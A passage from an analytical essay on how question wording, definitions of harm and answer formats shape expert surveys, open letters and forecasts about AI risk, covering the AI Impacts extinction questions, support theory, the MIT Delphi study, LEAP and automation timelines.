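| Answer | People, assuming 102 answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
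| Slow development | 40 | 39.2% |
| Pause temporarily | 16 | 15.7% |
| Keep the current pace | 26 | 25.5% |
| Other answers | 20 | 19.6% |

No single answer has a majority, but 56 of 102 respondents (54.9%) wanted either a pause or a slowdown. Playtech reports in its headline that almost 40% of researchers are calling for a slowdown. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development. If it is the same survey, Sandle describes a temporary pause as a stop, which sounds much more drastic.

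Merging the two answers is reasonable if the aim is to count everyone who wants slower development than now. But it doesn't mean that 55% would support either policy on its own. One expert might want a three-month halt to fix security problems but regard a general slowdown as a waste of years. Another might accept slower development but think a complete halt would be disastrous.

The 40 people who wanted to slow down could equally be grouped with the 26 who wanted to keep the current pace. On that grouping, 65% favoured continuing development at the current speed or slower, and only 16% are known to have wanted at least a temporary halt.

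The majority is also narrow. If five of the 56 had chosen to keep the current pace, the share would have been exactly half. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and there is no sign that this sample was random. The participants chose to answer an online survey, and Playtech doesn't report how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them. Playtech warns that the survey does not represent a consensus of the scientific community.

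The survey's timing may also have affected the results. Portfolio wrote on 4 October, in the middle of the survey period, that, with slight exaggeration, not a day had passed in recent weeks without an industry expert warning about the dangers of AI. These warnings could have changed researchers' opinions or made worried researchers more likely to take part.

Other answers in the survey suggest that the people who wanted slower development had different kinds of slowdown in mind. Asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by humans, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its designers didn't intend. Delaying the public release of new models might satisfy someone worried about misuse, but someone worried about misalignment may want companies to stop training them.

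Pessimism about AI can't explain the whole result. Only 29.1%, or about 30 people, expected AI to have a bad long-term effect on humanity, so at least 26 of the 56 who wanted to slow or pause development did not.

### What the three wordings leave open

The table compares the details in each question. The column for Cybernews follows Playtech's description.

| Detail | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan survey, 2024 | Cybernews, 2026 |
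| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems | AI in general | AI in general | Frontier systems |
| Who acts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| For how long | Five years | Not stated | "Temporary" for a pause, otherwise not stated |
| Whether rivals also slow down | Yes, all projects equally | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the speed is compared with | The speed in October 2023 | The fastest possible speed | The speed in October 2026 |

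The AI Impacts and Cybernews surveys at least both used the current speed of AI development as the reference point. The share who wanted slower development was 34.7% in AI Impacts and 54.9% in Cybernews, while the share who wanted to keep the current speed was similar (26.9% and 25.5%). The share who wanted faster development was 38.4% in AI Impacts and at most 19.6% in Cybernews.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Researchers may have changed their minds after three eventful years. But Cybernews asked only about frontier systems, and a researcher may want to slow those while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. These explanations can't be separated using the two numbers alone, and the "current speed" also differed between the two years.

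None of the three questions mentions a downside of slowing down. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, came closer by asking about AI risk alongside national leadership. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

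This wording makes respondents weigh a danger against something many of them value. Each respondent sets their own threshold, so the 61% could include someone who sees a 1% risk and someone who sees a 30% risk. An expert who thinks the risk is too high for the present race might want a treaty or better safeguards, not necessarily slower development.

### What people sign

IST ran its survey with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also published the best-known open letter calling for a pause. Newspapers and campaigners often cite such letters as evidence of what experts agree on. The four most prominent letters make very different demands.

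| Statement | Demand | Who should act | Duration or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, or governments if the labs don't act quickly | At least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Not stated | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Not stated | Until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |
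| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Build the tools needed to slow AI development | The US government should help | Use them only if slowing becomes necessary |

The extinction statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it does not mention the speed of AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, but none of them signed the pause letter, which would have applied to their own companies immediately. These choices are consistent, because a company head can consider reducing extinction risk a global priority and believe that the best response is to build the technology carefully and first.

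The statements also show why specificity and stringency need separate treatment. The 2025 statement's proposed prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is much stricter than a six-month pause, but the statement is vaguer about who would enforce it. A condition for lifting the ban is "broad scientific consensus", which someone would have to measure. Asking in a survey whether superintelligence can be built "with appropriate safeguards" might overstate that consensus.

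"Pacing the Frontier" specifies who should act but calls for little immediate restraint. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories want the US government's help in building tools to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary. The statement is therefore open both to people who think slowing down is already necessary and to people who doubt it ever will be but want the option.

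Some signatories wanted more than the statement called for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed and also wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". If the organisers had included that sentence, they would presumably have lost some of the 1,200 signatories.

People who draft such statements have good reason to look for wording that their intended signatories can agree on. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is unusually open about this. It outlines a pledge under which individual researchers, not their companies, would stop work if certain conditions were met, and its author asks for feedback on whether there is a version that researchers "might find palatable". If hundreds of people sign such a version, their agreement will partly reflect how well the author chose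 the wording.

Small changes in wording can include or exclude large groups. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI. People can support having that option without committing to use it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. But naming a date gives people a reason to reject the proposal. Some will think 2040 is too late, and others will object to planning for superintelligence at all.

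### Why signatures don't give an agreement rate

Calculating an agreement rate requires the number of people who answered, which a list of signatures does not include. If 2,000 people considered signing "Pacing the Frontier", 1,200 signatures would mean that 60% agreed. If 20,000 considered it, the share would be 6%.

People who don't sign a statement leave no record of their views, so knowing how many could have signed would not be enough to measure agreement. They may oppose the demand, find it too weak, fear their employer's reaction or never have seen the text. A survey can at least distinguish "strongly disagree" from "I don't know". It can also record that someone only somewhat agrees, while a signature count treats reluctant and enthusiastic signers the same.

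Signature counts are also a poor way to compare support for different statements, because the signatures may be collected differently. Anyone could sign the pause letter online, whereas the Center for AI Safety sought out scientists and other prominent people to sign the extinction statement. The pause letter, which was more specific and demanding, was therefore not necessarily more popular, even though it has more than 30,000 signatures and the extinction statement had about 350 when the center published it.

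Signatures provide some evidence that an anonymous survey can't, because the signatories publicly endorsed a text, and some took a professional risk in doing so. The 1,200 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that concern about speed exists inside the leading companies, whose researchers AI Impacts probably underrepresents, but they don't show how common that concern is there.

### Reports written to record agreement

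A consensus report involves its participants more than an open letter does, because they help to write it. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including academics, company researchers and officials, attended the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore. The organisers circulated a draft on research priorities and revised it over several rounds of comments. They wanted the final report to bring together points of broad consensus.

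Editing a text to reach agreement is a sensible way to draw up a research agenda, but it makes the finished text weak evidence of how much the participants agreed beforehand. If someone objects to a sentence, the drafters can soften or remove it, and readers of the final version won't know. By comparison, the organisers of a Delphi study can publish the ratings that remain far apart.

The choice of topics also made agreement easier. The organisers limited the report to technical research and left out AI policy, so participants didn't have to agree on whether anyone should slow down. They highlighted "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can cooperate without giving up much. One of the report's priorities is to define clear red lines for the loss of human control. People can support doing that even if they would draw the lines in very different places.

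*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also records disagreement among experts, in this case about whether automating AI research could dramatically speed up progress in the coming decade. It cites a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that progress in the next few years could squeeze six years of advances into two. The median was 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Members of both groups could endorse the research agenda from Singapore but might still disagree about a slowdown, because they expect AI to advance at different speeds without one.

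## How the description of the harm changes risk estimates

Detail gives people more to object to in a policy, but it can make a catastrophe easier to picture. A researcher asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster may struggle to imagine how it would happen. If the question describes an AI system that escapes human control and shuts down power grids, the researcher has a specific scenario to judge and may give a higher probability.

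Adding a condition to the description of a disaster can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because every disaster that fits the narrower description also fits the broader one. If comparable people give a higher estimate for the more detailed question, either their judgements conflict or they understood the questions differently from the people who wrote them. Policy preferences don't have this constraint, so an expert can consistently prefer one specific audit rule to audits in general.

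### How naming the parts of an event can raise its probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

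P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 19. The judged probability of a catastrophe is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

Now suppose the question lists ways the catastrophe could happen: a company loses control of a system, terrorists use AI to make a pathogen, or AI causes a catastrophe in some other way. In the theory, the support for the list is the sum of the support for its items, which is at least as large as the support for the event without the list. If the items have a support of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 2.1 and the judged probability rises to 2.1/(2.1 + 19), or about 10%. The event is the same, but the list brings to mind more ways it could happen.

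Listing the ways a catastrophe could fail to happen lowers the estimate. If that doubled the support for "no catastrophe" from 19 to 38 while the support for "catastrophe" stayed at 1, the original 5% estimate would fall to 1/39, or about 2.6%.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths have natural causes. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true share was above 90%, so naming the causes brought the estimate closer to the truth. An estimate that rises when the question gives more detail is therefore not necessarily less accurate.

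*Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (Sloman and colleagues, 2004) found that naming unusual examples can lower the estimate instead of raising it, probably because people focus on the weak examples and neglect the rest.

A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than one of its parts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that, in that year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also completely suspend relations.

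In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report averages of 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. Popular accounts often give 1% and 4% instead. With either pair of numbers, the analysts rated the combination at least three times as likely as the suspension, even though the combination can't happen without the suspension.

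The invasion gave the analysts a reason why relations might break down. Support theory allows for this result. Under the theory, a suspension with an invasion and a suspension without one must together have at least as much support as a suspension with no explanation given, but one of the two can have more support than the unexplained suspension on its own.

### The extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey

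The three extinction questions that AI Impacts assigned at random in 2023 allow a similar check. The outcome in all three was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third repeated the first but added a 100-year limit.

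For a separate question, all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Grace and colleagues published the medians and means in 2024. In the journal version of their paper, from October 2025, they also give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more to each version of the question.

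| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The version about loss of control had a median of 10%. On a natural reading, it describes a narrower event than the first version, since AI advances could also lead to extinction if people stay in control of AI and use it to fight a war. Yet the narrower event got a higher median, a higher mean and a larger share of answers at 10% or more.

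Judging by the spread of answers Grace and colleagues report, a 3.2-point gap between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 15.7% for any AI advance and 20.5% for loss of control, and medians of 5% and 10%. Only about 150 people answered each version that year, so that difference alone could be due to chance.

The medians exaggerate the size of the effect. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Here it doubled because the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, just past half. The 2024 median for the general risk was also 10% by a narrow margin, with 51% of respondents answering 10% or more.

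Adding the 100-year limit lowered both the mean and the share answering 10% or more, as logic requires. The difference between the effects of the two additions fits support theory fairly well, because a deadline rules out some scenarios without suggesting how extinction would happen, while "inability to control" suggests a cause.

Respondents may also have interpreted the loss-of-control question differently. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction. Some may have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely this would be to cause extinction. That probability can be higher than the overall risk without contradiction. Others may have excluded loss of control from their answer to the first question because they would attribute it to human failure rather than "AI advances". Asking respondents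 to restate the question in their own words would help to distinguish these interpretations from errors of judgement.

### A broader outcome with a lower probability

The question about long-run impact produced a larger anomaly. Respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9.0%, against 16.2% for the first extinction question. The 9.0% figure should be the higher one, because "extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction and respondents were told to assume that very powerful AI will exist. Sampling can't explain the gap, because largely the same people answered both kinds of question.

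One possible reason comes from support theory, which holds that people judge a possibility more likely when it is described explicitly. The extinction questions describe only the bad outcome. The long-run question also lists four alternatives, two of them good, which should make those alternatives seem more likely. Respondents with no firm view may also start from an even split between the outcomes and adjust it. An even split gives 20% to each of five outcomes, but 50% to extinction when the only alternative is that it doesn't happen.

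Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in meaning. A respondent might count permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad" if people remained healthy and comfortable.

The choice of question affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean answer to the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

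### Robust or incoherent

AI Impacts considers its main finding robust because the median answer was 5% or 10% for all four wordings. It reasons that anyone who gives at least a 5% chance to extinction from AI within 100 years, or to extinction from a particular AI-related cause, should give at least 5% to extinction from AI in general. By this reasoning, answers to the narrower versions are also evidence that the median researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more.

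The answers to the loss-of-control version don't fit that reasoning. Half of the researchers who answered it gave 10% or more, so the median for the general risk should be at least 10%, but the researchers asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%. A sceptic can fairly call these answers incoherent, and may doubt that most researchers had a stable probability in mind before taking the survey.

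Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording lead to large changes in responses, even the aggregate answer to a question is not an accurate guide to the truth.

The two readings are compatible. The finding that many AI researchers see a serious chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction doesn't depend much on the wording. In every version, at least 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and the median was at least 5%. But the survey can't establish whether the typical estimate is 5% or 10%.

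The mean estimates can't show how much of the risk researchers attribute to loss of control. Subtracting the mean for loss of control from the mean for all AI advances leaves minus 3.2% for every other cause combined, and a probability can't be negative.

### What "extinction or disempowerment" leaves unclear

News reports often shorten the outcome in these questions to "extinction". AI Impacts made it broader to include scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, which is some evidence that the share is low.

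Disempowerment can mean different things. One researcher might picture a few thousand survivors living under hostile machines, and another a comfortable population that has irreversibly handed every important decision to AI. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would disempower almost everyone, but some respondents might not count it because a few members of "the human species" would still be in charge.

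"Similarly" is meant to limit the answer to outcomes about as bad as extinction, but respondents have to decide which ones qualify. Extinction and disempowerment may also bring different causes to mind, as AI Impacts points out. Someone might associate extinction with a pathogen and disempowerment with the gradual replacement of people in the economy. Under support theory, naming both could raise the estimate above what respondents would give for "an outcome as bad as extinction".

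Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or disempowerment, because the medians for the two kinds of question are close. This inference is weak. The medians are close partly because people round their answers, and the mean for extinction or disempowerment is seven points higher than the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, which should include them. If the question format can make a part look almost twice as likely as the whole, similar medians are little evidence of what respondents were picturing.

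Comparing the harm to another disaster doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this threshold is in one respect lower than extinction. But the item covers only decisions made by AI systems, which may exclude harm from people who use AI to build weapons. A researcher who gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance may also not call it "plausible".

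### What counted as a catastrophe in the MIT Delphi study

The MIT Delphi study used a much lower threshold than extinction. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated its severity over the five years to September 2030 by distributing 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable in another area on the scale. The examples include a global collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state and a loss of electricity in several countries.

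According to the study's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of more than 10% if companies and governments make no additional effort to address them. Saeri and colleagues list the five risks with the highest average severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the mean.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
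| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

An expert could rate a harm as "catastrophic" based on financial losses alone, though people who see that word next to "a million deaths" may assume that the experts were predicting something like a pandemic. The financial threshold is far easier to reach. The scale treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. US regulators generally value a life saved at around $10 million or more, which would make a million deaths equivalent to around $10 trillion or more.

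The researchers originally set the threshold for catastrophic harm at $10 billion. They raised it after testing the scale on six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. But the level below catastrophic still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

Losses may reach even $100 billion without an unusual event if they accumulate. One expert wrote that it would be hard, using practical measures, to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would also exceed the $100 billion threshold, although AI is responsible for only part of the total. Another expert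 asked whether the study meant all the harm AI does or only the additional harm compared with a world without it. An AI system that makes biased medical decisions might do a lot of harm by the first measure and none by the second, if the doctors it replaces were just as biased.

The descriptions of the risks may also have affected the ratings. Of the 24 risks, only the two with the highest probabilities in the table have descriptions that mention "mass harm". An expert who reads that a risk consists of capabilities that could "cause mass harm" has already been given the outcome whose probability they are asked to estimate, though these two risks may well be the most dangerous.

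The experts then repeated their estimates for a world in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. They kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts.

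Saeri and colleagues also warn that 10% is only a reference point, and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The count of 18 out of 24 risks could therefore change with the scale. The confidence interval for false information already extends below 10%.

### Why the probabilities of the 24 risks can't be added

The study doesn't show that some catastrophe is almost certain, even if 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing one. The 18 probabilities can't simply be added, because they would total at least 180%. Treating the risks as independent gives a possible figure of at least 85%, since the chance of avoiding all 18 would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, but the study doesn't support that figure either.

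The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". "Competitive dynamics" is mostly a cause of other risks. If a company rushes out an unsafe model to beat its competitors and someone uses it for a cyberattack, one disaster could count towards three categories.

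The risks are also likely to be correlated, because a world in which AI advances quickly and governments fail to regulate it would be more dangerous in most of the 24 categories at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. For the five risks in the table, that probability could be anywhere from 21.5%, if the other four catastrophes happen only when one from dangerous capabilities does, to 89.9%, if no two ever happen together.

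Support theory predicts that people's estimates for the parts of an event will add up to more than their estimate for the whole, so even perfect categories without overlap would not solve the problem. The more finely a survey divides AI risk, the larger the sum is likely to be. In this study, different experts also rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 people rating each. Saeri and colleagues think experts may be especially concerned about the areas they work in.

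### Fifty deaths or a million

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

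| Detail | MIT Delphi study | LEAP, ninth wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial damage | More than $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms | Comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy | None |
| Deadline | September 2030 | End of 2050 |
| What each estimate covers | One of 24 risks | An event with any AI-related cause |
| Respondents | Specialists, rating risks they know | Experts, superforecasters and the public |
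| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The money threshold is about the same in both surveys, but the death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. The MIT study's definition of a catastrophe is therefore easier to meet through $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's is much easier to meet through 50 deaths, since a single plane crash can kill more people than that. LEAP's forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

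LEAP's 62% is about three times MIT's 21.5%, but LEAP's event is far less severe and has 20 more years to happen, so the difference doesn't mean that LEAP's experts are three times as worried.

The comparison reverses when the deadlines are closer together. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. A quarter of their 62% estimate for 2050 is about 16%, which is lower than the MIT panel's 21.5% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. A disaster that could involve as few as 50 deaths from any AI-related cause therefore got a lower probability than a catastrophe from a single type of risk.

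Wording might explain some of this, but so might several other differences. The MIT experts could count losses that build up over five years, or harm to democracy, whereas LEAP's question was about an event. MIT's figures are means and LEAP's are medians. MIT's respondents also specialise in AI risk. The comparison shows that the two headline figures don't contradict each other, but it can't isolate the effect of the definition.

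LEAP's own questions allow a closer comparison, because the same panel also forecast a far larger catastrophe, one killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The estimate for a major harm event by the same date was at least 12 times as high. This difference is sensible given how much the two harms differ in severity, but it also shows that a risk percentage is hard to interpret without the definition of the harm.

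The panel's answers were also logically consistent, with a higher probability for the broader event. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, and the chance of one from any cause at 15%. These forecasters gave both estimates, whereas each researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw only one version of the extinction question. People probably find it easier to be consistent when they are also asked about the broader event.

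The size of the harm may determine which group seems more worried. Superforecasters gave LEAP's event with at least 50 deaths a higher probability than experts did. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by Grace and colleagues, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The two surveys had different participants and took place four years apart, so attitudes may have shifted. Even so, someone can expect AI to cause a deadly accident within 25 years and still consider extinction very unlikely.

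## Percentages, odds, dates and scenarios in forecasting questions

Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction and other catastrophes, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post that Williams wrote with the institute. When the institute asked for a percentage, the graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. When it later asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

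The event and the deadline were the same both times.

### Percentages and odds

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The gap for AI is almost as large as the gap between the better-known figures of 5% and 1 in 15 million, which are not specifically about AI.

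Besides changing the format, the institute showed respondents ten examples of probabilities before asking for odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the last of these. Respondents may have looked for an example that seemed about as unlikely as extinction and entered a number near it.

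The "1 in" format could also lower estimates by itself. Someone who thinks of percentages as whole numbers can't go below 1% without answering zero, while every extra zero after "1 in" makes the risk ten times smaller. Because the second survey was a follow-up, respondents had also already thought about the subject. The results can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, examined the effects of answer format and example risks separately in three studies of unlikely hazards. Estimates differed strongly between answer scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and showing people other risks for comparison didn't weaken this effect. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, so both the format and the examples could have lowered the graduates'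 answers. But Persoskie and Downs found no evidence that comparisons made people's estimates more consistent with their own ratings on other scales.

Format seems to matter less for some other forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* collected predictions about three studies in development economics and randomly varied the reference values, the units, and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. The predictions were generally robust to these changes. Perhaps this is because people have some idea of what a normal experimental result looks like, whereas forecasts of human extinction have no past cases to draw on.

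AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that its own median of 5% is a badly expressed tiny number. It argues that a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were confused attempts to express minuscule risks too. AI Impacts knew of only one study that had observed the effect. It also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, although they had presumably had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events.

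The college graduates' answers weaken the rounding argument. Their median was also 5%, not 0% or 1%, and people from the same sample then said 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. Perhaps most of them had no real guess to round. They may have written "5%" to mean "unlikely but possible" on a scale from 0 to 100, and "1 in 15 million" to mean the same thing as odds.

AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the format should affect them less. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents "at some scale". Even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered researchers' estimates by a factor of 1,000, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000. Testing this would require asking a random half of a researcher sample for odds and the rest for percentages.

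Lower answers wouldn't necessarily be better, as AI Impacts also notes. At a constant rate, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 means roughly one extinction in 1.2 billion years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but the graduates' odds still look too low, even without counting any danger from technology. The institute's research director says in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the tournament's own numbers could be too high or too low.

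### Every task or every occupation

Two descriptions of nearly the same event can also produce dates decades apart. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two versions of a question about when machines would be able to outperform people at all work.

One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions excluded aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. In both versions, respondents were told to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

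| Milestone | Answers in 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap surprised Grace and colleagues because occupations seem to consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should presumably be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers put the automation of every occupation more than sixty years after the automation of every task.

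Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several. One is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a world war might give a later date for occupations. But this would explain a gap of 69 years only if researchers thought such a disruption both likely and long-lasting.

The preceding questions also differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science and healthcare. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case is likely to be more cautious than someone who reads "every task" and pictures typical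 ones. Support theory would also predict this, since thinking of obstacles to an event lowers its judged probability.

Respondents may also have understood the words differently. Grace and colleagues think, from their experience of testing the questions, that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Some respondents may have given the date when employers will actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Others may think that a job is more than its tasks, because a manager also has to decide what needs doing and answer for the result, and in that case the two dates don't conflict.

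The method of combining the answers may have widened the gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The year 2047 is therefore not the median of the researchers' best guesses. When opinion is divided, a few people can move the 50% year a long way. Suppose 52 out of 100 researchers are certain that machines will do everything by 2050, and 48 are certain that this won't happen before 2150. The average passes 50% by 2050. If three of the 52 change sides, the average stays at 49% until at least 2150. The real answers were less extreme, but they varied widely, and the two milestones were only ten years apart at the 10% mark.

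The wording also affects how much researchers seem to have changed their minds. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 narrower tasks, also forecast in both years, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the difference arises because most of the narrower tasks were expected within a few years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. Still, a journalist could accurately report a shift of 1, 13 or 48 years, depending on the question.

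### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Grace and colleagues also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. Half received fixed probabilities and said how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that the milestone would have happened by each.

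Counting from 2023, the 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away (2040) among people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) among people given fixed years. Fixed years also produced later dates in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally, and the published date of 2047 combines the two.

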